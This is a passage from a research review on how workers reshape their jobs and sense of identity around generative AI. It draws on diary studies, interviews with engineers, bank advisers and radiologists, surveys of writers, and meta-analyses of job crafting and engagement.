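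Each evening, participants who had used ChatGPT that day rated how productive and how accomplished they felt on a six-point scale. Of the 86 diary entries that involved ChatGPT, 56 (65%) rated productivity at 5 or 6, but only 30 (35%) rated accomplishment that high. Participants often felt more productive than accomplished. Kobiella and colleagues report no ratings for days without ChatGPT, so the gap may have been normal for people on this course.

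The participants' explanations are more informative than their ratings. Some thought asking questions and getting answers was too easy to count as an accomplishment. One said using ChatGPT sometimes felt like cheating, and another was sad that their own creativity usually couldn't compete. But one participant felt accomplished after taking four attempts to write a prompt that produced a usable script, because finding the right prompt had been the work.

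In interviews after the two weeks, people mostly traced their sense of accomplishment to ownership, control and contribution. One participant was pleased to have produced three pages in half an hour, then realised that they had only typed a question and copied the answer. Their sense of accomplishment came from redoing the text. Participants complained that correcting ChatGPT's output slowed them down, but correcting it made the result feel like theirs. Law and Varanasi similarly mention practitioners who discovered "progressive ownership" as they adjusted a tool's output.

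Part of AI managerial labour therefore takes time but also gives workers a sense of pride, and a better tool could remove both the work and the pride. When Kobiella and colleagues asked how people would feel if ChatGPT's output were perfect, one participant first thought they would feel less accomplished, but added that this might change once everybody worked that way. Kobiella and colleagues expected that people using GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, might need to rework less and might rate their accomplishment differently.

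A later study by Yidan Yin and others supports the link between involvement and meaning. According to Penn State, where Yin works, people who had AI generate responses and then copied them reported nearly 20% less ownership and 10% less meaningfulness. People who used AI to work on their own ideas reported about the same levels as people who worked without it.

People can also use AI actively and still feel replaceable. *How Generative AI Activates and Detracts Individual Earned Dignity in Creative Ideation* describes an online experiment with a tool for generating ideas. People felt more strongly that they had earned their worth when the tool led them to something unexpected and useful, but felt more dispensable when they became fixated on its suggestions. How fixated they became depended partly on their prior creativity and general trust in AI.

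### Juniors and seniors at a software company

Experience also affects what people fear losing. Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024), in *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, surveyed 35 engineers at a mid-sized software company in the United States in mid-2023. They interviewed 11 engineers, six juniors with less than five years' experience and five seniors with more. They sorted the answers by three needs from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation.

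| Need | Junior engineers | Senior engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Feared that relying on AI would stop them developing their skills | Felt little threat and saw few uses for AI in their own work |
| Autonomy | Wanted to own their code and take pride in it | Wanted to stay responsible for the code and for supervising juniors |
| Relatedness | Thought seniors were stuck in old habits | Thought juniors might use AI carelessly |

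Both junior and senior engineers protected their existing view of themselves. Some juniors used AI only for small tasks so that they would keep learning, or described it as just another tool. Engineers also tended to see AI as a danger to other people rather than to themselves. One junior worried about people who would enter the profession later, while seniors thought AI could automate customer support and junior positions. Another junior knew that people had ChatGPT write scripts, "which is, in fact, my entire job", but couldn't imagine trusting AI-generated code.

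Schmitt and colleagues conclude that protecting their identity helped engineers preserve their skills, and they question the common assumption that AI will erode expertise. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence because they did not test anyone's skills. A junior engineer who intends to work problems out alone may stop doing so when a deadline approaches. The engineers could also still choose whether to use AI. Managers ran hackathons on generative AI and talked about it enthusiastically, but the legal department told staff not to enter proprietary data into ChatGPT.

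Some of the reasons engineers had in 2023 for not worrying about AI no longer hold. One senior engineer was not very worried because AI wasn't writing the functions in their code. Three years later, Sumner's agents translated all of Bun in 11 days. The difference between juniors and seniors may still hold, because people who are still learning a craft have more to lose from skipping the practice. The study was small and covered only one company, and it doesn't show that either group was more likely to end up in crisis or growth.

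### Bank advisers and radiologists

The reviews of job crafting also draw on two interview studies of older AI. These studies cannot show how people respond to generative tools such as ChatGPT, but they do show how people rebuild a sense of purpose when software takes over part of their expertise. Perez, Conway and colleagues (2024) studied radiologists in *Me, my work and AI*. Three of the four researchers had earlier interviewed 27 employees of a French bank, mostly customer advisers, for a 2022 article.

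From 2016, the bank used software that predicted what its customers would do. It gave each adviser a list of people to call, products to offer and a suggested script. Until then, advisers had chosen whom to contact and taken pride in knowing their customers. Many now felt their managers trusted the software more than them, although the managers didn't understand its predictions either.

The advisers responded with all three forms of crafting:

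- They changed their tasks by passing the phone calls to trainees and by ignoring recommendations that they thought unsuitable.
- They changed their relationships by getting closer to customers, for instance by visiting elderly people at home or helping with matters unrelated to the bank's products.
- They changed their view of the job, and came to see themselves less as experts on banking and more as people who understood a customer's life.

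The advisers' new view of their job reflected their daily work, and their managers accepted it. After about two years, the managers had seen the limits of the predictions and no longer insisted that advisers follow them closely. If they had kept insisting, the advisers might have thought of themselves as trusted counsellors while reading from a script. An employer's acceptance of the new role may therefore help determine whether a threat leads to growth.

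The interviews took place in 2018 and 2019, so people had to recall how they felt when the software arrived. The advisers also found reassurance in providing trust and personal understanding, which they thought AI could not offer. They may find this less reassuring now that a chatbot can hold a sympathetic conversation about someone's plans.

Perez and colleagues interviewed 54 people for the radiology study, including radiologists, technologists, hospital directors and engineers. Besides approach and avoidance crafting, they found what they call **identity crafting**, in which people develop strategies to redefine who they are professionally after AI is introduced. This overlaps with cognitive crafting, but one can occur without the other. For example, a radiologist may come to see reading routine scans as less important without changing her idea of what a radiologist is.

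Perez and colleagues also found that hospitals and professional bodies influenced how radiologists crafted their jobs. A freelance illustrator usually has no comparable institution to help decide which tasks remain hers.

### What the reviews of identity and meaning add

*Becoming Hybrid* (Schmid, Schieder and Weeger, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of how working with AI affects professional identity and found five kinds of outcome, a wider range than crisis and growth. Some people felt threatened, some stopped identifying with their role, some identified with it more strongly, and some developed a hybrid identity that included working with AI. In the fifth group, the outcomes diverged. Schmid and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which people work on their identity, and cases from the studies above seem to fit each.

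| Identity work | What people do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | Defend their identity | A junior engineer uses AI only for small tasks in order to keep learning |
| Developmental | Expand it | A participant in the diary study takes pride in finding the right prompt |
| Integrative | Reconfigure it | A designer comes to see herself as a manager of AI tools |

This scheme can describe people whom Law and Varanasi's account leaves out, such as the junior engineer, who is not in crisis but has not grown into a new role either. Schmid and colleagues also found that identities change gradually and in repeated steps, so a single interview may take place partway through the change.

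In their review, the outcome depended on whether people saw AI as complementing their expertise and autonomy or as challenging them. That still leaves the question of why people see it one way or the other. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Work in the Digital Era*, a systematic review of digital technology in general, offer part of an answer by starting with the job itself. They describe a sequence:

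1. Technology changes features of the job, such as autonomy, the use of skills, feedback and relationships.
2. These changes affect the ways in which people find meaning, for example by mastering a skill, acting on their values or seeing that their work makes a difference.
3. Workers cope with the changes in different ways, and their circumstances, from their employer's policies to the wider society, influence how this turns out.

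An illustrator who switches from drawing pictures to correcting generated ones uses less of her skill, so she has fewer chances to master it. But if she can now illustrate ten children's books a year instead of two, she may see more clearly that her work matters to readers. Reframing her role around the books could help her notice this gain, but it would not restore her lost drawing practice.

The management researcher Sarah Bankins and the philosopher Paul Formosa tried to weigh such gains and losses in *The ethical implications of artificial intelligence (AI) for meaningful work* (2023). They distinguished three ways of using AI at work: replacing some tasks, giving people the job of "tending the machine", and amplifying people's skills. The narrative designer who imagined correcting extra fingers feared tending the machine, while his colleagues who saw themselves as directors hoped AI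 would amplify their skills.

They and two co-authors have since applied the approach to generative AI. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (Montefiore, Formosa and colleagues, 2026) assesses its effects on five aspects of meaningful work: completing a whole task, cultivating skills, doing something significant, autonomy and belonging. They expect wider access to creative work and say that AI could bring tasks together for one person to do, but they also see threats of deskilling, lost autonomy and isolation. They describe a shift from creating to curating and expect creative careers to become less secure.

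Law and Varanasi argue that AI breaks jobs into piecework. This can happen to one person while tasks come together for another on the same project. A writer who generates the pictures for her own book completes more of the project herself, while the illustrator who would have drawn them may get only the corrections. Similarly, AI can give newcomers access to a craft while deskilling trained illustrators, and the newcomers' gains don't make the illustrators' work more meaningful. Many of Vimpari's participants were excited that people without artistic training could now make images, but some worried that this would devalue professional skill.

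Montefiore and colleagues add that the five aspects depend on one another, so a loss in one can spread to the others, or a gain in another can make up for it. For example, a designer who loses the skill to judge an image also loses some autonomy, because she must accept whatever the tool produces. Their article is an ethical argument and does not measure how often this happens. It is most useful as a checklist for researchers, who might otherwise ask only whether people find their work meaningful overall.

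### Growth, or making the best of a loss?

One objection to describing re-framing as growth is that people may only be adjusting to something they can't prevent. An illustrator who can no longer earn a living by drawing has a strong motive to decide that drawing was never what mattered about the work. Tims, Bakker and their colleagues left cognitive crafting out of their questionnaire for a similar reason, because they saw it as passive adaptation. The objection is stronger with generative AI because people may have little choice about the change. Several of Vimpari's participants expected market pressure to make image generators mandatory.

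Scripter (2026) argues in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that activities become meaningful to people through their history, so a new source of meaning may not make up for the loss of an old one. He is writing mainly about unemployment, in response to the argument that people can find the benefits of work in other activities, but the same could apply within a job. Someone who has drawn for 20 years may come to enjoy directing a tool and still have lost something that directing can't replace.

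Growth and adjustment are therefore compatible, and a worker may not know which explains her change of mind. Adjusting to a loss may also be better for her than lasting resentment. But the difference matters to anyone deciding how to introduce AI, because if workers who say they are content have merely given up hope of keeping the part of the job they loved, their contentment is a poor argument for taking that part away.

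Interviews held after the change cannot settle the matter, because people in both situations could sincerely say that their ideas were always what counted. Researchers would need other kinds of evidence:

- **What people valued beforehand.** If illustrators ranked their ideas above their drawing before the tool arrived, their later view is probably not a consolation. If the ranking reversed only after they lost the drawing, it might be.
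- **What they choose when the choice is free.** An employer could let a random half of its illustrators draw by hand for some projects, with the same pay and more time. Those who had re-framed their role as a matter of growth should mostly keep directing the tool.
- **Whether the job changed too.** The bank advisers did more of the work that they now said mattered most. A designer who calls herself a creative director but spends her days repairing images has gained much less.
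- **Whether the new view survives better tools.** Practitioners who had staked their worth on ideas may now be moving it to judgement, where AI helped much less in the Procter & Gamble trial. If they move it each time the tools improve, they are probably retreating.

Researchers would also have to follow the people who leave. Interviews with working designers miss anyone who changed occupation because they found the new role unbearable, so they make re-framing look more common and more successful than it is. None of the studies of generative AI described here compared people's values before and after the change, or followed those who quit. The bank study comes closest to showing growth, because the advisers' work changed along with their view of it, but even they were responding to a tool they had not chosen.

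## Why do some workers expand their jobs while others protect them?

In response to the same software, the French bank's advisers expanded their job by getting closer to customers and protected it by ignoring recommendations and passing phone calls to trainees. Researchers mostly attribute such choices to whether workers see AI as an opportunity, which leads them to take on more, or as a threat, which leads them to pull back. Surveys support the link between opportunity and expansion fairly well. The link between threat and retreat is weaker, and many people expand and protect their jobs at the same time.

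### Does AI go with more job crafting at all?

Nobody has a good single figure for how closely AI use is linked to job crafting. Jiang, Long and Hu (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of AI application on employees*, combined 150 results from 64 papers. They counted job crafting as one of 26 positive behaviours, along with performance, creativity and knowledge sharing. Across 43 results for these behaviours, the average correlation with AI use was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.39). They give no separate figure for job crafting, so its correlation could be well above or below this average.

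The results also varied widely. Judging by the spread that Jiang and colleagues estimate, the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.7. Part of the variation depends on what the AI does.

| Kind of AI | Examples | Correlation with positive behaviours | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people do what they could hardly do alone | Data analysis programs | 0.44 | 19 |
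| Saves time on familiar tasks | Virtual assistants, service robots | 0.31 | 15 |
| Replaces people in repetitive work | Sorting robots | 0.09, not statistically significant | 3 |
| Manages people | Monitoring devices, automated decisions | −0.22 | 2 |

Chatbots and image generators would belong in the top two rows, depending on how someone uses them. The correlation was also higher in knowledge-intensive industries (0.42) than in labour-intensive ones (0.21). But AI use also correlated with harmful behaviour, such as hiding knowledge and withdrawing from work (0.27, from only eight results), and with negative feelings, such as anxiety and job insecurity (also 0.27).

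Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *How does organizational AI adoption affect employees’ job crafting behaviors?*, found almost no overall link between AI adoption and job crafting. They surveyed 487 employees of five Chinese companies three times, a month apart, between April and June 2025. Employees first rated how far their company had adopted AI, then how they felt about AI, and finally how they crafted their jobs. Adoption correlated at 0.020 with approach crafting and 0.060 with avoidance crafting.

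These figures are probably so much lower than 0.32 because a company can adopt AI without changing much for a particular employee. The positive behaviours that Jiang and colleagues pooled also include outcomes such as productivity, which AI may raise even if people leave their jobs as they are.

### The appraisal account

Suppose that an advertising agency gives two copywriters the same chatbot, and both can now draft an advertisement in a third of the time. One expects to spend the spare hours learning to plan campaigns, and asks for a bigger client. The other expects the agency to need fewer copywriters, and keeps to clients who insist on human writing. The appraisal account explains their behaviour in three steps:

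1. **AI changes the job's demands and resources.** It can remove dull tasks or give people more control over their work, but they also have to learn it and may fear that it will replace them.
2. **The worker appraises the change.** A challenge appraisal is a judgement that AI is an opportunity to learn or achieve more. A hindrance appraisal is a judgement that it is an obstacle or a threat.
3. **The worker crafts the job to match.** Challenge appraisals lead to approach crafting and hindrance appraisals to avoidance crafting.

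The copywriters experience the same change in their work but appraise it differently.

Sun and colleagues take the first step from the demands–resources model and the other two from the transactional model of stress, in which people judge what an event means for them and then choose how to cope. They suggest that this judgment can also reverse. For example, an employee may welcome generative AI while it relieves her of repetitive work, then see it as a threat once she depends on it.

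Sun and colleagues connect resources with challenge appraisals and demands with hindrance appraisals, but this is too simple, because in the demands–resources model a challenge is itself a kind of demand. The copywriter who learns to plan campaigns, for example, has more to do and is glad of it. Researchers therefore can't tell how workers appraise AI from a list of what it adds to their jobs, and have to ask them.

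Qiao pays more attention to what happens between appraisal and crafting. In the studies reviewed, people who saw AI as a challenge tended to be more absorbed in creative work, while those who saw it as a threat tended to feel less secure in their jobs. Qiao also includes two kinds of passion among these intermediate states. Harmonious passion means working hard out of enjoyment while still being able to stop, and obsessive passion means working hard under an inner pressure that is difficult to control.

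### Four surveys of the account

Four surveys tested parts of this sequence. Cheng, Lin and Kong (2023) studied companies' adoption of AI. He, Teng and Song (2024), in *Linking employees’ challenge-hindrance appraisals toward AI to service performance*, studied service employees. Yan and colleagues' *Approach or avoidance?* focuses on generative AI, and Liu and colleagues examined autonomy and anxiety.

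| Survey | Participants and design | What went with approach crafting | What went with avoidance crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Employees surveyed in three waves; supervisors rated their crafting | Challenge appraisals | Hindrance appraisals |
| He and colleagues | 297 employees, one survey | Challenge appraisals (general crafting) | Not measured separately |
| Yan and colleagues | 316 employees, three waves | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
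| Liu and colleagues | 487 employees, three waves | A sense that AI gives autonomy | Anxiety about AI |

Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing the whole account because they linked a company's adoption of AI to employees' appraisals, and then to their crafting. They used Bindl and colleagues' promotion-focused and prevention-focused scales, which closely match approach and avoidance. According to Qiao, the links also depended on how much control employees believed they had over their lives.

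However, the supervisors may have missed some of the crafting. Tims and Bakker pointed out that managers don't always notice it. An employee who avoids difficult tasks also has a reason to hide it.

Yan and colleagues asked employees how generative AI might affect their careers, the skills they need and the threats they face. When employees believed that their company looked after its staff, awareness of these effects went with harmonious passion and approach crafting. When they believed that it did a lot for outsiders, such as through charity or environmental projects, this awareness went with obsessive passion and avoidance crafting.

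Yan and colleagues reason that a company's good works can make its employees defensive because those who expect AI to take over some of their tasks may resent seeing money go to the company's public image instead of their training. They add that Chinese employees tend to respond less favourably to such projects than Western employees do, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The separate findings on how companies treat staff and outsiders also give no clear prediction for employees of a company that treats both well.

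Liu and colleagues report coefficients for each step, all on five-point scales. Each additional point of adoption went with 0.119 points more AI-supported autonomy, and each point of autonomy with 0.370 points more approach crafting. Adoption also went with 0.263 points more anxiety, and each point of anxiety with 0.151 points more avoidance crafting. Multiplying the steps gives the indirect effects:

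through autonomy: 0.119 × 0.370 ≈ 0.044

through anxiety: 0.263 × 0.151 ≈ 0.040

The multiplication shows that 0.044 and 0.040 are the indirect effects of adoption through autonomy and anxiety, and Liu and colleagues label them that way in their table. Their text instead describes them as the effects that remain after accounting for autonomy and anxiety. Both effects are small. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible adoption rating would correspond to about 4 × 0.044 ≈ 0.18 points more approach crafting through autonomy.

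Job crafting is therefore more closely related to employees' feelings about AI than to their company's adoption of it, but some feelings matter much more than others. Based on the squared simple correlations, autonomy accounts for about 13% of the variation in approach crafting, while anxiety accounts for only about 2% of the variation in avoidance crafting.

### Do threatened workers craft differently, or just less?

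The reviews appear to disagree about people who see AI as a hindrance. Qiao concludes that they do more avoidance crafting, while Sun and colleagues write that they become less motivated to craft their jobs. But Sun and colleagues also write that hindrances lead to prevention-focused crafting, citing Cheng and colleagues for both claims.

Much of the conflict between the studies Qiao describes comes from their questionnaires. Some used separate scales for each kind of crafting. *Promoting or Preventing?* (Xu, Qin and Zhang, 2025), for example, surveyed 324 people with the same scales that Cheng and colleagues had used. Others used a single scale for crafting in general, including Emilisa and colleagues' survey of employees in Jakarta.

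| Survey | Measure of crafting | Employees who saw AI as a hindrance reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Separate promotion and prevention scales | More prevention-focused crafting |
| Xu and colleagues | Separate promotion and prevention scales | More prevention-focused crafting |
| He and colleagues | One scale, 4 items | No increase like that seen with challenge appraisals |
| Emilisa and colleagues | One scale, 13 items | Less crafting |

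A general job-crafting scale mostly measures what people add to their jobs or improve. A copywriter who works only for clients who want human writing might score low on it, even though she has deliberately changed her job.

The original studies support this reading, with one reservation. In their abstract, He and colleagues link challenge appraisals to job crafting and hindrance appraisals to job insecurity, but report no link between hindrance appraisals and crafting. Their study therefore doesn't show that threatened employees craft less. Cheng and colleagues measured the two kinds of crafting separately and found a link between hindrance and prevention-focused crafting, which doesn't show a general decrease either. Sun and colleagues also cite a study of robots by Song and others for the decrease, but as they describe it, that study measured task, relational and cognitive crafting, which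 don't separate approach from avoidance.

The data from Liu and colleagues offer a more direct check, because the same employees answered questions about both kinds of crafting. Anxiety is not quite the same as a hindrance appraisal, but it is close. More anxious employees did slightly less approach crafting (a correlation of −0.105) and slightly more avoidance crafting (0.149). The questionnaire had 23 approach items and 7 avoidance items. If Liu and colleagues had averaged all 30 into one score, its correlation with anxiety would have been

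(23 × 0.896 × −0.105 + 7 × 0.911 × 0.149) / (30 × 0.79) ≈ −0.05,

where 0.896 and 0.911 are the standard deviations of the two kinds of crafting and 0.79 is that of the combined score. A single score would have suggested that anxiety hardly matters, or that it reduces crafting a little, and the increase in avoidance would have disappeared.

The findings of Qiao and of Sun and colleagues can therefore both be partly right. Workers who feel threatened probably do somewhat less to expand their jobs and somewhat more to protect them. The differences in questionnaires may not fully explain why the results differ, because the surveys also covered different occupations and countries.

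### Does the evidence favour appraisals too easily?

Qiao also concludes that what people perceive or know about AI relates to their job crafting mainly through their appraisals. In several studies, the direct link with crafting became weak or disappeared once researchers accounted for appraisals. However, Qiao excluded studies that tested only a direct link, so the review was less likely to find evidence that AI matters in other ways.

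The disappearance of a direct link can also be easy to misread. Suppose that introducing AI made every employee more hopeful, and that this hope was the only reason they crafted their jobs. A statistical model that included hope would show no direct link between AI and crafting, even though AI had caused all of the crafting. Researchers would be wrong to conclude from this that AI hardly mattered, because its whole effect came through hope.

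Opposite effects can also cancel out. Among the employees Liu and colleagues surveyed, adoption went with more autonomy, which went with more approach crafting, but also with more anxiety, which went with less. A rough calculation from the simple correlations gives

0.145 × 0.367 + 0.345 × (−0.105) ≈ 0.053 − 0.036 = 0.017,

which is close to the observed correlation of 0.020 between adoption and approach crafting. The near absence of an overall link is therefore what one would expect if adoption encouraged some employees and discouraged others. The calculation can't show that this is what happened.

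As Qiao describes them, four of the 12 quantitative studies, including Yan and colleagues' survey, did not measure whether people saw AI as a challenge or a hindrance. In another of the four, by Dong and others, employees who talked about AI more at work felt more confident using it, and more confident employees did more to adapt their jobs. People may hold back because they don't know how to use a tool, even if they think well of it.

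The order of events is uncertain too. A worker who has successfully rearranged her job around AI may come to see AI as an opportunity because of that success. Liu and colleagues could not rule this out, even though they surveyed workers in several waves, because they measured adoption only in the first wave, feelings only in the second and crafting only in the third. They could not see whether anyone's crafting had changed. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to ask about both feelings and crafting in every wave.

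### Seeing AI as both a rival and a partner

Many people don't see AI in just one way, which makes the appraisal account harder to test. In a study by Einola and Khoreva that Qiao reviewed, employees found AI both enabling and constraining, and approach crafting occurred alongside avoidance crafting in the same organisation.

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) measured such mixed views directly in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, a survey of 403 professional writers recruited to match the United States population by age, sex and race. The writers answered separate questions about how far they saw generative AI as a collaborator and as a rival, and reported how they had changed their work since it arrived. The table shows the change in each kind of crafting, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude,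 holding the other attitude constant.

| Kind of crafting | Rivalry | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Avoidance | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Task | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Relational | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Cognitive | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Varanasi and colleagues had expected writers who saw AI as a rival to do mainly approach crafting, because avoiding tasks would concede ground to a competitor, but both attitudes were associated with both approach and avoidance crafting. The link with relational crafting was stronger for writers who saw AI as a rival, which fits the idea that people who feel in competition with AI turn to other people, for example for a colleague's expertise.

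The researchers then sorted the writers into four groups. The largest, with 146 people, scored high on both attitudes. On a seven-point scale, this group scored about 0.8 points higher for both approach crafting and avoidance crafting than writers who scored low on both attitudes. Writers who saw AI only as a rival did not differ significantly from the low scorers on either kind of crafting. Seeing AI as a rival may therefore do little to change how people work unless they also see a use for it.

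The size of the groups is less certain. Varanasi and colleagues deliberately looked for writers with positive and negative views, so strong opinions are probably more common in their sample than in the profession. Three groups also fitted the data slightly better than four, but the researchers' theory was based on four.

This is not a direct test of hindrance appraisals, because a rival can spur people on. Varanasi and colleagues distinguish rivalry from the fear that makes people withdraw. But under the appraisal account, people with a favourable view of AI should have little reason to avoid things, so the strong link between collaboration and avoidance crafting is hard to explain. One possible explanation is that a writer who finds AI helpful can use it to drop tasks she dislikes, and may need fewer dealings with people she doesn't get along with.

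Another explanation is that some people agree with more items on a questionnaire, or do more job crafting of every kind. This could also explain why approach and avoidance crafting had a correlation of 0.376 in the survey by Liu and colleagues, although they were almost uncorrelated in the earlier research that Zhang and Parker cite. Generative AI may have made both kinds of crafting easier, but researchers would need records of people's behaviour to be sure.

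### What differs between people

Some of the factors linked to job expansion are workers' own traits. Sun and colleagues cite research by Wang and others in which employees who believed they controlled their own lives were more likely to see technology as a challenge. In a study of gig workers by Zhu and others, algorithmic control was associated with more job crafting among people who focused on gains, and this association was weaker among people who focused on avoiding losses.

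People can also respond to the same threat in opposite ways. Lin and others studied employees who felt less employable after their workplace adopted AI and robots. Those who could clearly picture themselves in a future job did more to develop their careers, while those who couldn't did less. *AI awareness and employee boundary-spanning behavior* offers a possible explanation based on conservation of resources theory. People usually defend what they have when they might lose it, but they may invest time and energy in change if they have enough to spare or can no longer avoid changing. The copywriter who fears for her job might therefore learn to plan campaigns after all, once she is sure the agency will stop paying for first drafts.

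### What employers can change

Employers cannot easily change employees' outlook, but they can change some of what it depends on. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, so it shows which workplaces have more job crafting, but not whether a new policy would produce it.

**Leaders' example and motives.** *Being proactive in the age of AI* (2023) tested whether leaders encourage job crafting when they visibly support AI, using an experiment and a field survey with samples from the United States and China. Sun and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that employees treat such leaders as role models. But employees also judge leaders' motives. Li and colleagues found that leaders' own efforts to adapt their work to AI had a weaker link with employees' crafting when employees thought the leader wanted to make a good impression, and a stronger link when they thought the leader wanted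 to improve performance. A manager who praises AI in speeches but never uses it may therefore do little to encourage job crafting.

**Consistent personnel policy.** Sun and colleagues describe a study by Xiao and others of employees whose companies used AI to analyse staff data. Employees who found their company's personnel practices consistent had more confidence in the software and were more likely to see it as a challenge and to craft their jobs. Clear rules also went with more crafting among gig workers, whose platforms use algorithms to guide and track them. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for AI that manages people, but from only two results. Perhaps workers tolerate such systems better when they know the rules.

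Of the writers who saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator, 59% said their workplace encouraged its use. Those who saw it only as a rival were the most likely to say their workplace discouraged it (23%). Employers' policies may have shaped these attitudes, or writers may have chosen employers who shared them.

**Support and workload.** Yalin Tang surveyed 282 employees and found that awareness of AI was associated with both challenge and threat appraisals. Support from the organisation strengthened the link with challenge appraisals and weakened the link with threat appraisals. This support can be as ordinary as an IT helpdesk or a colleague who answers questions. Sun and colleagues also cite a study in which nurses with heavier workloads were less keen to use technology to craft their jobs. People need some spare time to experiment, and they lose it when an employer claims all the hours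 that AI saves.

**Knowledge of AI.** Qiao describes knowledge of AI as a buffer against threat, but in one of the two studies cited for this, He and colleagues found that it strengthened the link between hindrance appraisals and job insecurity, as well as the link between challenge appraisals and job crafting. A hotel receptionist who understands what a booking system can do may have better reasons to worry about it. Training might therefore help employees who already see an opportunity and increase the worries of those who don't, unless the employer also tells them what will happen to their jobs.

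Sharing knowledge across the organisation may work better than leaving each employee to learn alone. Liu and colleagues found an indirect link of 0.156 between adoption and approach crafting where employees reported a lot of knowledge sharing, and a non-significant 0.015 where they reported little. The indirect link between adoption and avoidance crafting was 0.045 where sharing was low and close to zero where it was high. But employees' ratings of knowledge sharing and adoption had a correlation of 0.81, so many may have been rating a general impression that their company was keen on AI. That makes it hard to attribute these differences to knowledge sharing in particular.

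Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Research on the Dual Path Influence Mechanism of Organizational AI Readiness*, surveyed 398 manufacturing employees in three waves. They found that employees' motivation to learn partly explained the link between a company's readiness for AI and its employees' job crafting. This too suggests that giving people information is not enough if they don't want to use it.

### Can people learn to craft their jobs with AI?

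In a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, van Ingen (2025), in *Crafting the AI-Integrated Workplace*, tested a two-week online course that employees took by themselves. They watched videos, did exercises and set themselves goals in three modules:

- finding tasks for which AI would be useful
- seeking resources, such as knowledge and support from colleagues
- optimizing demands by making work processes simpler or more efficient

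A group of 28 people who took the two-week course and a comparison group of 33 who did not take it answered the same questions before and after. Those who took the course gained more in how often they used AI (by 1.08 standard deviations), how much they optimized demands (0.87) and how well they felt AI suited their tasks (0.81). These are large effects for such a short course. Seeking resources did not change, and neither did proactive or innovative behaviour overall. Van Ingen suggests that two weeks may be too short to learn to seek resources. It may also be easier to streamline one's own work than to get help from busy colleagues.

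The results are less impressive once one considers who was missing. About 65.5% of the people assigned to the course dropped out, compared with 31.9% of the others. Those who finished were probably the keenest. If everyone who dropped out of the course had gained nothing, the average effect on AI use among all who started would have been only about

0.345 × 1.08 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations.

The groups were not properly randomised, and everyone rated their own behaviour. The thesis is a reasonable basis for a larger trial, which would need to assign people at random, follow them for months and count the dropouts. That trial should also measure avoidance crafting, because a course that teaches people to streamline their work could also teach them to withdraw from tasks their colleagues rely on.

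## Does reshaping work with AI leave people better off?

People who find AI helpful and reshape their jobs tend to report more satisfaction, more energy and better performance. Researchers have not shown that the reshaping produces these benefits, because nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, and satisfied people may be more likely to reshape their jobs. The evidence on learning is firmer because it comes from experiments. These suggest that people can finish an unfamiliar task without understanding it if they let an AI tool do it, but can learn a good deal if they have the tool explain it.

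Using AI and crafting a job around it can have different effects. If a chatbot halves the time a grant writer takes to draft applications, the time saved is an effect of the tool. Suppose she then spends the free afternoons visiting the projects she writes about, and enjoys her work more because of those visits. That added enjoyment is an effect of crafting. A trial that gives a chatbot to a random half of the staff, like Dillon and colleagues' trial of Copilot, measures the combined effect of the tool and any crafting that follows, so it can't show how much the crafting contributed.

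### What the reviews report

Sun and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied what leads people to craft their jobs around technology, and had seldom studied the results. The results reported in the studies they reviewed were favourable. Employees who crafted their jobs were more satisfied, performed better, were more resilient, found more meaning in their work and worried less about losing their jobs. Gig workers who crafted their jobs were more committed to the platforms they worked through.

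Sun and colleagues write that crafting leads to better performance and higher well-being, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. Their sources on performance include a one-off survey by He and colleagues. They cite two articles by Parker and Grote on well-being, but say elsewhere that these articles mention job crafting only briefly.

All these outcomes concern individuals. Sun and colleagues found no study that linked employees' use of technology to craft their jobs with results for the whole organisation. Law and Varanasi's review cannot fill this gap because it is mostly qualitative.

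### How much does job crafting help in general?

Research on job crafting without AI gives a baseline. *Longitudinal meta-analysis of job crafting shows positive association with work engagement* (Frederick and VanderWeele, 2020) looked at whether people who craft their jobs feel more energetic, dedicated and absorbed at work. It pooled studies that measured people more than once, to reduce the risk of mistaking crafting for a cause of engagement when it is an effect. Engaged people may have more energy for crafting.

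Across 15 studies, people who crafted their jobs more were later more engaged, by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.58). With a difference of that size, about 64% of people who crafted a lot would be more engaged than the average person who crafted little. An earlier meta-analysis that included one-off surveys found a difference of 1.01 standard deviations, or about 84%, so one-off surveys seem to exaggerate the benefit considerably.

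Even 0.37 may be too high. For three of the studies, Frederick and VanderWeele had to rely on the plain correlation between crafting at the start and engagement at the end, which doesn't adjust for how engaged people already were. Few of the studies took personality into account. Four of the studies were trials of job crafting training, and only two of those reported significant results.

Some kinds of crafting also had stronger links with later engagement than others. The figures in the table can be read roughly as correlations.

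| Kind of crafting | Link with later engagement |
|---|---|
| Increasing structural resources, such as chances to develop | 0.18 |
| Increasing social resources, such as feedback | 0.10 |
| Increasing challenging demands | 0.05 |
| Decreasing hindering demands | −0.03, not statistically significant |

This order is not encouraging for generative AI, because the tools make it especially easy to shed tedious work and attempt harder tasks, which had the weakest links with engagement. Asking colleagues for feedback had a stronger link, and some people ask less often once they can use a chatbot. But the studies predate ChatGPT, and handing a dull task to a machine may feel quite different from avoiding it.

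Crafting might improve people's lives by changing their jobs, for example by giving them more autonomy. Holman, Escaffi‐Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Does job crafting affect employee outcomes via job characteristics?*, using data from 58 samples and 20,347 employees. The explanation held up fairly well for resources. People who sought more resources in their tasks or from other people tended to have more of them, and people with more resources reported higher well-being and better attitudes to their jobs.

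The explanation worked much less well for demands. Employees who took on challenges had somewhat more demanding jobs, and people with more demanding jobs were under more strain. Multiplying the two links gives an indirect effect on strain of

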